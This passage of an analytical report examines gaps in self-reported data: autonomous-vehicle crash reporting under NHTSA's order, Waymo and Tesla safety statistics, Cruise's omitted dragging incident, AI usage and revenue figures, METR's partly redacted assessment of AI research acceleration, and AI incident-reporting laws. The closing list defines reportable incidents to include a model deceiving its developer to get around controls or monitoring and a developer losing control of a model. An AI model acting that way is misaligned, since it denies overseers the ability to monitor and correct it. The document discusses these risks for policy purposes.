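Some dangerous driving won't appear in any of the four measures. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, after three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo pointed out that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. A taxi that drives into a closed lane has no test driver to take over, and it isn't immobilised unless it gets stuck there.

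Police may catch some of these cases. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a self-driving car break a traffic law can issue a notice, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours. After a traffic stop, the officer may leave the notice in the car, and the Assembly found no clear way for police to check that the DMV received it. Another driver filmed the Highway 280 incident, and the video spread on social media. Under the new rules, the DMV can demand information from a company based on a credible report on "publicly accessible platforms".

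## Crash reports and company safety statistics

California's reports cover only one state, and until 2026 they left out most commercial robotaxi trips. The national record comes from a federal crash-reporting order that NHTSA first issued in June 2021. NHTSA served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and the list now has 106, including carmakers, software developers and robotaxi operators. Under the current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

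### Which crashes count

A company must report certain crashes on public roads if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. An attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if the car rejected it. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out any crash in which the driver took over just before impact. NHTSA chose 30 seconds to allow for the handover of control and for drivers who are unsure whether they or the car are in control.

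| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
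| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

The crash totals for robotaxis and for cars using Level 2 assistance can't be compared because their reporting triggers are so different. The data include a robotaxi that scrapes a bollard, but not a car using Level 2 assistance that slides into a ditch and needs a tow, as long as no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital.

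### The break in June 2025

These rules took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had to report the worst crashes within a day. They also had to report Level 2 crashes if a vehicle needed towing, and robotaxi operators had to report any property damage. If two companies were involved in the same crash, such as a manufacturer and an operator, both had to report it, whereas now one report is usually enough.

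Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 100 crashes a month, 10 of which are reported by two companies, making 110 reports. In 20 of the other crashes, another vehicle bumps the robotaxi and does less than $1,000 of damage. The new rules remove the 10 duplicates and these 20 crashes, so the count falls by 27% to 80 reports, even though the number of crashes is the same. Slight bumps are common in the real data. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

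Researchers can remove the duplicates, because NHTSA gives reports of the same crash a shared identifier. They can also track airbag deployments and hospital cases before and after the order changed, since both versions cover them. Minor injuries are harder to track. If a driver bumps a stopped robotaxi, causing $500 of damage and a sore neck that doesn't need a hospital, the new wording doesn't seem to require a report.

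Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report if they had no crashes. This saves paperwork, but when a company files nothing, readers can't tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report them.

When commenters asked for a different time window in 2026, NHTSA kept the 30-second one, partly because changing it would make trends harder to compare with earlier years.

### Counts without rates

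NHTSA warns that the reports are not a representative sample of crashes. Robotaxis carry many sensors and cameras, so their operators can usually report a crash quickly and in detail. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and a manufacturer whose cars don't transmit crash data may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. A manufacturer that learns of a larger share of its cars' crashes therefore looks more dangerous, just as an AI company that catches more misuse looks worse.

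Manufacturers can miss even fatal crashes. Consumer Reports (2026) describes two involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. Ford's programmes for collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system weren't designed to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants companies that are technically able to detect crashes to be required to do so. NHTSA replied to such comments that companies must already act on information from any source, but that requirement doesn't help when a company has received no information.

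Companies don't have to report miles or fleet size, so outsiders calculating crash rates look for those figures elsewhere. Mengesha and colleagues used milestones from Waymo's announcements and a trade association's yearly estimates, which put the total for all self-driving vehicles in the United States at 145 million miles by May 2025.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance prices, shows how rough crash rates can be when mileage is estimated from company announcements. It found 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026 and estimated that Waymo had driven about 116 million miles there, or 5.6 crashes per million miles. It divided those miles among the cities by each city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven by the end of 2025. This gave Austin 7.3 million miles for its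 74 crashes, or about 10 per million. But Waymo was growing fast in Austin, so the city's share of recent miles was larger than its share of the total. Waymo's published running total for Austin rose from 6.3 million miles in September 2025 to 15.8 million in March 2026, so it drove at least 9.4 million miles there during the study period, and the true rate was below 8 crashes per million miles.

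### What Tesla's 17 narratives contained

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025. For most of the following year it was the only operator of an automated driving system to withhold every crash narrative as confidential business information. It argued that competitors could use the narratives to judge its progress, and that it would "suffer financial harm".

Outsiders had to draw conclusions from the few fields they could see. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 crashes and got one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own safety report put the average driver at one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis seemed to crash four times as often.

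In May 2026 Tesla dropped its confidentiality claims and released all 17 narratives for crashes up to March. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* summarises each one. In eight cases another road user ran into the Tesla, six times while it was standing still. In a ninth, a dog ran into the Tesla's path. In six cases the Tesla hit something while its software was driving: a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a utility pole, a parked tow truck and, twice, a kerb (once after a puncture). In the other two crashes, a remote operator was driving.

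The fourfold comparison was weak, mainly because the federal reports include contacts that most counts of human collisions would miss, such as a pedicab clipping the mirror of a stopped car. The estimate of miles was also rough. Other people caused many of the crashes, but that doesn't weaken the comparison, since they also run into human drivers. The comparison could also understate the software's risk, because every robotaxi had a safety monitor on board who may have prevented crashes that the software would have caused on its own.

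Two Tesla robotaxis crashed while remote operators were driving them. In July 2025 a car wouldn't move forward, so the safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over and drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026 another remote operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Remote staff at other services usually advise the software rather than drive the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

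The reporting form has a field for the type of driver, but in these two reports Tesla either left it blank or listed someone in the car. The public could therefore learn about the remote drivers only from the narratives. Tesla first entered "Remote" in that field for a third such crash, in Houston, which Electrek (2026) reported in July.

Most of the narratives made Tesla look better than its critics had assumed, so secrecy probably damaged its reputation. Tesla may have thought the few awkward cases were worth hiding. It may also have applied the same policy to every report, since it does much the same with driver assistance.

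### The reports that are still redacted

Tesla still withholds nearly all the crash narratives for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), its Level 2 systems. It has filed nearly 4,000 Level 2 crash reports, about 85% of the industry's total, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated on 15 October 2026. Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9% of these reports, and it also withholds the software version and whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. Tesla's large share of the reports doesn't by itself show that its systems are dangerous, because its cars probably drive more miles with assistance on than any other company's, and they send back a lot of data.

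Electrek has identified some of the fatal crashes by comparing the remaining fields with local news. It converts the recorded time to local time, checks the city, the type of car and the outcome, and confirms that no other crash that month fits. By October it had matched nine. In one, a motorcyclist died at an intersection in Moraine, Ohio. News reports had called the other vehicle only "a sedan", but the federal data showed that it was a Tesla with driver assistance engaged.

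A crash report doesn't show that the system caused the crash. The driver may have overridden the system or switched it off up to 30 seconds earlier, and a reader would look for that in the narrative, which is withheld. NHTSA can see the full narrative but keeps it secret unless the agency's chief counsel rejects the claim of confidentiality.

### Waymo's published rates

Waymo voluntarily publishes the miles its cars have driven without a human driver, along with a list of its crashes that researchers can match to the federal reports. It compares its crash rate in each city with a rate for human drivers, which it calculates from police reports and state mileage data. The human rate covers passenger vehicles in the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, including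 *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

| Crashes per million miles, to March 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Any reported injury, San Francisco | 0.70 | 7.25 | −90% |
| Any reported injury, Los Angeles | 0.91 | 2.42 | −62% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
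| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

In September 2026, Waymo extended the results to the end of June, covering just over 270 million miles. It reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

Some of Waymo's choices favour its cars, but not by enough to explain the gap. The largest adjustment is for crashes by human drivers that nobody reports to the police. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the police figure has to be divided by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.7 per million miles instead of 3.91, and Waymo's would still be 73% lower.

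Waymo's cars are newer than the average car and have better safety equipment, but their age explains little of the difference in injury claims. In a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering more than 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

No outsider audits Waymo's mileage either. But the company would have had to overstate its miles more than fivefold to create a false advantage of this size, and that would be hard to hide in cities where people can see how many of its cars are on the road.

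The size of the advantage in a particular city is less certain. Waymo's injury rate is only slightly higher in Los Angeles than in San Francisco, but its advantage looks much larger in San Francisco because the human rate there is three times as high. Any error in how Waymo weights the human data by area would therefore matter a lot.

The advantage also depends on the type of crash. Through March 2026, Waymo's cars were in 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with an expected 60, and 73 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 139. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so readers can't tell from these totals how often its cars caused the crash.

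The evidence is thinnest for the worst crashes. A 94% reduction, or 47 fewer serious crashes, implies about 50 expected crashes and 3 actual ones, so a few more would change the percentage noticeably. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for one. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results don't cover freeways, from which California barred Waymo's cars in November. They also combine many versions of the software, so a recent decline in safety could be hard to see among so many older miles.

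### Tesla's safety claims

Tesla executives have called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one with a human driver. In a letter of 16 June 2026 that the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal accused the company of using misleading statistics, relying largely on a Reuters investigation from May. They made four main criticisms:

- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal figures for crashes that left a vehicle needing a tow. Towing is more common, so human drivers looked worse. A federal figure for airbag crashes was available.
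- It compared its cars with all cars on American roads, which are much older on average and often lack modern safety features.
- It counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds.
- It relied on data that its cars transmit automatically, so a crash that destroyed the transmitter might go uncounted.

Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile coverage or damage to a car's communication systems can prevent it from recording some events. In its older Autopilot reports, Tesla described the same five-second rule as conservative because it includes some crashes that happen after the driver has taken over. The rule is broader than counting only crashes with the system still on, but it is narrower than NHTSA's 30-second window.

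The result can change considerably depending on how long after the system is switched off a crash still counts against it. Suppose Tesla's customers drive 100 million miles with the system on and another 100 million without it. Twenty crashes happen with the system on or within five seconds of switching it off, 10 happen between 5 and 30 seconds afterwards, and 100 are unrelated to it. A 30-second window would count 30 crashes against the system, while a five-second window would count 20 and treat the other 10 as human driving.

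| Window | Crashes counted against the system | Crashes counted against human drivers | Apparent advantage of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 20 | 110 | 5.5 times safer |
| 30 seconds | 30 | 100 | 3.3 times safer |

The longer window isn't necessarily the right one. A driver who takes over and crashes 25 seconds later may have made an unrelated mistake, while one who crashes after 8 seconds may have been trying to escape a situation the system created. Publishing crash counts for several windows would let readers judge for themselves.

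Outsiders can't easily separate crashes involving FSD from those involving Autopilot in the federal reports, because Tesla redacts the field that names the system. Electrek has to guess which one was in use from what the car was doing, such as turning at an intersection. NHTSA doesn't require companies to submit their public safety statistics for verification, and in May 2026 it said marketing claims were outside the scope of its review of the crash-reporting order.

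### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly, the state acted against Cruise after claims that the company had paused the video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA under the federal order also left out the dragging.

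California's DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the longer video from Cruise. It suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise never got them back. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports. General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service.

NHTSA can't share information that a company has claimed as confidential, even with a state government, unless the agency rejects the claim. Since April 2026, California has required companies with any type of permit to send their crash reports to the state as well, in the federal format. But the same company writes both reports and can omit the same information from each.

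## What the gaps do to forecasts and policy

NHTSA could fine Cruise for omitting from its crash reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian. No regulator has similar power over most AI usage and revenue figures, but economists, forecasters and officials still rely on them. Gaps in these figures affect conclusions about jobs, economic growth and how soon AI might replace the researchers who build it.

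### Job exposure measured from Claude's logs

In March 2026 two of Anthropic's economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, introduced a measure of how far AI has entered each occupation. Anthropic calls it observed exposure. They calculate it in five steps:

1. Take O*NET's list of tasks for about 800 occupations.
2. Keep the tasks that a language model could in theory make at least twice as fast, either alone or with extra software. The ratings come from a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues.
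3. Count a task as covered if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude.
4. Give it full weight if Claude does the task automatically, and half weight if a person works on it with Claude.
5. Average the results for each occupation, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it.

Suppose a clerk spends 50% of the week entering data, 30% writing letters and 20% at the front desk. If Claude's logs contain automated data entry, letters written jointly with people, and nothing resembling front-desk work, and joint work counts at half weight, the clerk's exposure is 50% + 15% + 0%, or 65%.

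Computer programmers had the highest exposure, at 75%, while 30% of workers had none. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but the observed figure was 33%. Fortune (2026) wrote that such gaps show "actual adoption" is a fraction of what is possible, though it explained that the data came from Claude.

The 33% figure probably underestimates the share of tasks people do with any AI, because Claude's logs don't cover use of ChatGPT or Gemini. For example, Anthropic never saw Claude authorise drug refills, but a pharmacy's software could be doing this with another company's model. The figure could also overestimate how much work AI does, because a task that passes the threshold counts as covered for everyone in the occupation, even if few of them use AI for it.

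Massenkoff and McCrory then used the Current Population Survey, an official household survey, to look for effects on jobs. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers has not risen measurably faster than among those with no exposure. They estimate that they could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point.

Misclassifying occupations as exposed or unexposed to AI makes a real effect harder to detect. Suppose AI raises unemployment by 1.2 points among exposed workers, and a fifth of the workers classified as unexposed are exposed through other companies' AI. Unemployment in the comparison group then rises by 0.24 points, leaving a gap of 0.96 points, just too small to detect. The error is probably smaller in this study, because the comparison group consists of workers such as cooks, dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics.

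Other researchers have used employment data that don't come from AI companies, with mixed results. Anthropic cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 6% to 16%. Gimbel and colleagues found the change in the mix of occupations unremarkable. Massenkoff and McCrory found a 14% drop in the rate at which young people start jobs in exposed occupations, but it is barely statistically significant. They caution that young people who didn't start these jobs may have stayed in their old ones, found different ones or returned to education. Payroll records can show that employment of young programmers is falling, but researchers still need a measure of who is exposed to AI to attribute the fall to it.

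### From saved minutes to national productivity

In January 2026 Anthropic used Claude conversations to estimate how much AI could raise labour productivity growth across the American economy. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person with and without its help. Anthropic weighted the time savings by how long workers in each occupation spend on the task, then added up the results across occupations. It concluded that widespread use of AI could raise annual growth in labour productivity by 1.8 percentage points for a decade.

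This assumes that Claude's work is always usable, so they multiplied each saving by Claude's success rate on the task. They also considered how tasks fit together. A teacher who plans lessons twice as fast still has to spend the same hours in the classroom. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When it is below 1, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit the gains from the rest, and when it is above 1, workers can shift towards the tasks where AI helps most.

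| Assumption | Added growth per year, from chat data | Added growth per year, from API data |
|---|---|---|
| Time savings only (σ = 1) | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Adjusted for success rates | 1.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Tasks depend on each other (σ = 0.5) | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Both adjustments | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Workers can shift between tasks (σ = 1.5), no success adjustment | 2.2 points | 2.6 points |

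An extra 0.6 percentage points of annual productivity growth would make output per hour about 6% higher after ten years, while an extra 2.6 points would make it about 29% higher. The biggest source of this spread is σ, which researchers can't estimate from the logs because the logs record only the tasks people bring to Claude.

People also choose which tasks to give Claude. In the API data, Claude succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours, and in chats the figure was about 19 hours. A benchmark with a fixed set of software tasks put the same model's limit at 2 hours. Chat users can correct Claude as they go, which explains some of the difference, but they may also avoid tasks they expect to fail. If so, the success rates overstate how well Claude would do across the whole economy, and even the adjusted estimates are too optimistic. The age of the data biases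 the estimates the other way, because the conversations date from November 2025 and Claude has improved a lot since then.

### Extrapolating revenue and spending

Epoch AI forecast when Anthropic's annualised revenue would overtake OpenAI's by fitting a constant growth rate to each company's figures, which came from company announcements and press reports. Anthropic's revenue was multiplying by 10 a year and OpenAI's by 3.4. On those trends they would meet in August 2026, at about $43 billion, with a 90% range from February 2026 to April 2027. Allowing for Anthropic's slower recent growth moved the estimate to December.

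Anthropic seems to have caught up around the end of March. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined run rate at roughly $55 billion at that point. Anthropic's run rate had more than tripled in three months, from $9 billion to about half of that total. The simple forecast put the crossover about five months too late, though the actual date was within its range. The companies' own plans were further off. Anthropic had reportedly projected growth of fourfold or less for all of 2026, but its run rate had grown sevenfold by the end of July.

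The comparison slightly favours Anthropic because it books the full price when a customer buys through a cloud platform, while OpenAI books only the share it receives. If this raised Anthropic's figure by 10%, it would have moved the crossing by only about a month, because Anthropic was gaining fast. The same 10% would matter much more to an investor comparing the two companies' sales today.

Better accounts don't necessarily produce better forecasts. Anthropic's first S-1 gave third-quarter revenue only as a multiple, 86 times the $197 million of late 2024, or about $16.9 billion. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out in *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) that this was the first quarter in which revenue grew by fewer dollars than in the quarter before. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (2026), it found that every growth rate in the filing implied revenue of at least $193 billion next year, but continuing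 the third quarter's slowdown implied about $82 billion. This uncertainty comes from the company's short history, and more disclosure would not remove it.

You and Bye calculate that if the two companies' revenue kept growing tenfold every two years, it would match the size of the current world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but use it to show that within six years, either growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the economy.

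Other analysts work backwards from spending to estimate how much companies must earn to justify their investment in AI infrastructure. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, compared several of these estimates and found them close together, at $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion in added AI revenue a year by 2030. They describe this as five to six times what the companies make now, which implies about $500 billion today. You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion for the whole generative AI market. Revenue would have to grow 12- to 15-fold from that baseline. The two baselines presumably count different things, since the smaller one removes double counting and accounting rules don't define "AI revenue". So although the estimates for 2030 are close, the growth needed to reach them depends heavily on the baseline.

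### A forecast that depends on one laboratory

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, unless companies deliberately slow down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

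The biggest influence on the new forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier. Staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and holding about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

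Lifland and colleagues inferred from these two numbers that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this figure is to use the 80% as an exponent, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. The table applies the same formula to the rest of METR's range. The second row uses 50% because METR was more confident that AI caused most of the acceleration than that it caused 80%.

| Share of acceleration due to AI | If progress is 1.3 times as fast | If 2 times | If 3 times |
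|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

A speed-up at the low end would give little reason to revise a forecast. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one well-known forecaster had already expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Lifland and colleagues' main model assumes a factor of 1.7 and gives a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. The date moves later when they assume the speed-up was only 1.2 in May.

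METR's public evidence is a composite of benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Outsiders can test the models Anthropic has released, but Mowshowitz notes that those models alone could suggest a single jump rather than lasting acceleration. The case for lasting acceleration depends on the scores of unreleased models, which METR took from Anthropic's records. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to run those models itself.

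Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and hasn't seen the full report. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That would hurt Anthropic commercially, and it is also a serious concern for anyone worried about a race between AI companies.

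Lifland and colleagues also ran several simpler models, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the models use data from Anthropic. One extends a graph of how much of Anthropic's research is automated, and another extends Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In informal Slack polls, staff put that speed-up at about 12 times. METR (2026) had concluded in May that an earlier staff survey was little evidence of overall risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

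Cotra finds the 12-fold figure plausible for a different reason. Doubling overall progress without extra computing power would require researchers to find better methods two to three times as fast. If finding them depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, the rate grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would need four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises the labour needed to perhaps ten times as much. But this calculation starts from METR's estimate that progress has doubled, so it can't confirm that estimate.

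News coverage left out much of this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", and credited an independent monitoring group. That group, METR, reached its own judgement but relied on data from Anthropic.

### Fast and slow diffusion

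People who expect rapid change point mainly to revenue, benchmark scores and speed-ups inside AI laboratories, figures that come mostly from AI companies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Outside surveys fit their view better. AI assists with 6.3% of American work hours, most firms using it do so in three or fewer business functions, and nine in ten executives in one survey had seen no effect on employment or productivity.

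Some sceptics also use company data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios mean little because the companies decide what counts as a task and as success, but differences in definitions alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

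The two sides often disagree less than their figures suggest, because AI can progress quickly in a laboratory while spreading slowly through an economy. Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast while a typical accounting firm uses them only to draft emails. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most people had expected too little progress, while AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to take the leaders' predictions about capability seriously, but it doesn't test what they say about jobs.

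### Putting a range on what is missing

When some providers publish nothing, an honest estimate starts with the worst cases. Suppose providers with 60% of all AI use report that 30% of it is for work, and the rest say nothing. If x is the share of work among the silent providers, then

true work share = 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × x = 18% + 0.4x.

The true share of use that is for work lies between 18%, if none of the use at the silent providers is for work, and 58%, if all of it is. The range is 40 points wide because those providers account for 40% of use. Narrowing it requires an assumption or new evidence about them, and sampling more conversations from the other companies won't help.

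| Assumption about the silent providers | True work share |
|---|---|
| None | 18% to 58% |
| Their work share is at least as high as the others' | 30% to 58% |
| Their work share is between 20% and 50% | 26% to 38% |
| Their work share is the same as the others' | 30% |

Anyone who quotes 30% as the work share of all AI use is making the last assumption, usually without saying so. The second assumption would be reasonable if the providers that don't disclose sold mainly to businesses. The 60% market share may also be a guess. If it could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, the range for the work share with no other assumptions widens to 15% to 65%.

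A survey can test these assumptions because it can cover every provider people use. If a survey found that 32% to 38% of all use is for work, the silent providers' work share would have to be between 35% and 50%, which would rule out the last row. The survey could also be wrong, but its results for the reporting providers can be checked against their logs. If those providers' users say that 30% of their use is for work, matching the logs, we can have more confidence in the other users' answers. If they say 40%, respondents probably overstate their work use, or the survey and the logs are counting different things.

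The calculation also supports the usual defense of company data, that imperfect figures are better than none. Without any reports, the true share could be anything from 0% to 100%. Reports from 60% of the market remove more than half of that range, even if companies published them because the numbers were flattering. But the reports help only if they are accurate and readers consider the whole remaining range. A reader who treats 30% as the answer could make a worse decision than one who has no data and knows it.

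### Known and suspected bias

A reader should correct for a known bias but widen the range to allow for a suspected one. Showing that a figure is biased requires comparing it with a better measure of the same thing. We know that Anthropic's survey respondents aren't typical workers, because far too many have computing jobs, and that Microsoft's figures for China leave out the market leader. Such comparisons can also reveal bias in official data, as they did with the Census Bureau's old question about AI.

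There are good reasons to suspect that Claude's success rates are too high for the wider economy, but nobody has shown that they are, or by how much. There are also reasons for caution about METR's assessment, though they don't show that its estimate is wrong or in which direction. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, but it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

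The evidence is firmer that Anthropic's public statements left something out. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public statement was defensible, but it didn't tell readers how close the estimate was to 2.

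Automatically discounting what a company publishes isn't a good solution. A sceptic who halved Anthropic's growth projection for 2026, assuming that companies exaggerate, would have been even more wrong than Anthropic was.

### Company figures in official documents

The St. Louis Fed says that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, but this claim is based only on Ramp's customers. That caveat is in the data notes, so speeches and budget forecasts that repeat the claim won't include it. Writers who find Ramp's series in the bank's FRED database may also credit the Federal Reserve for numbers that come from Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards.

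The California State Assembly's overview of self-driving rules is a better example of how company data can help policymakers. It includes a count, probably supplied by the company, of the times Waymo's cars stopped during the San Francisco power cut. Even if the count missed some stops, it gave legislators a sense of the problem's scale that videos on social media couldn't.

Anthropic's safety policy relies most heavily on company data. As Cotra summarises it, the policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Anthropic meets if progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if automation by AI is a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

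The choice of baseline could change that conclusion. Suppose a benchmark score used to rise by 10 points a year on average and by 12 in its best sustained period, and now rises by 20. That is twice the old average but only 1.7 times the old best, so the threshold hasn't been met. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, and Brinsa notes that a slow stretch before late 2025 may have made the later increase look larger. Outsiders would need more of the redacted data to settle the question.

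Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This was more forthcoming than its August statement, perhaps because misleading investors can lead to lawsuits, though its research may also have sped up between the two. Lifland and colleagues now call for an urgent pause or slowdown in frontier AI development, largely because of METR's estimate. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators see the evidence before they decide.

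## Laws and bills on reporting incidents and usage

Congress could use a subpoena to see the evidence on one company at one moment. To get comparable figures regularly from every company, lawmakers have to require reports. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring them for serious AI incidents. Congress has several bills on the use of AI at work, but the one aimed at AI providers' usage data would make reporting voluntary.

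### Who must report an incident, and how soon

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, as any of four events:

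- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

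A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control. If a foreign spy stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under the first category.

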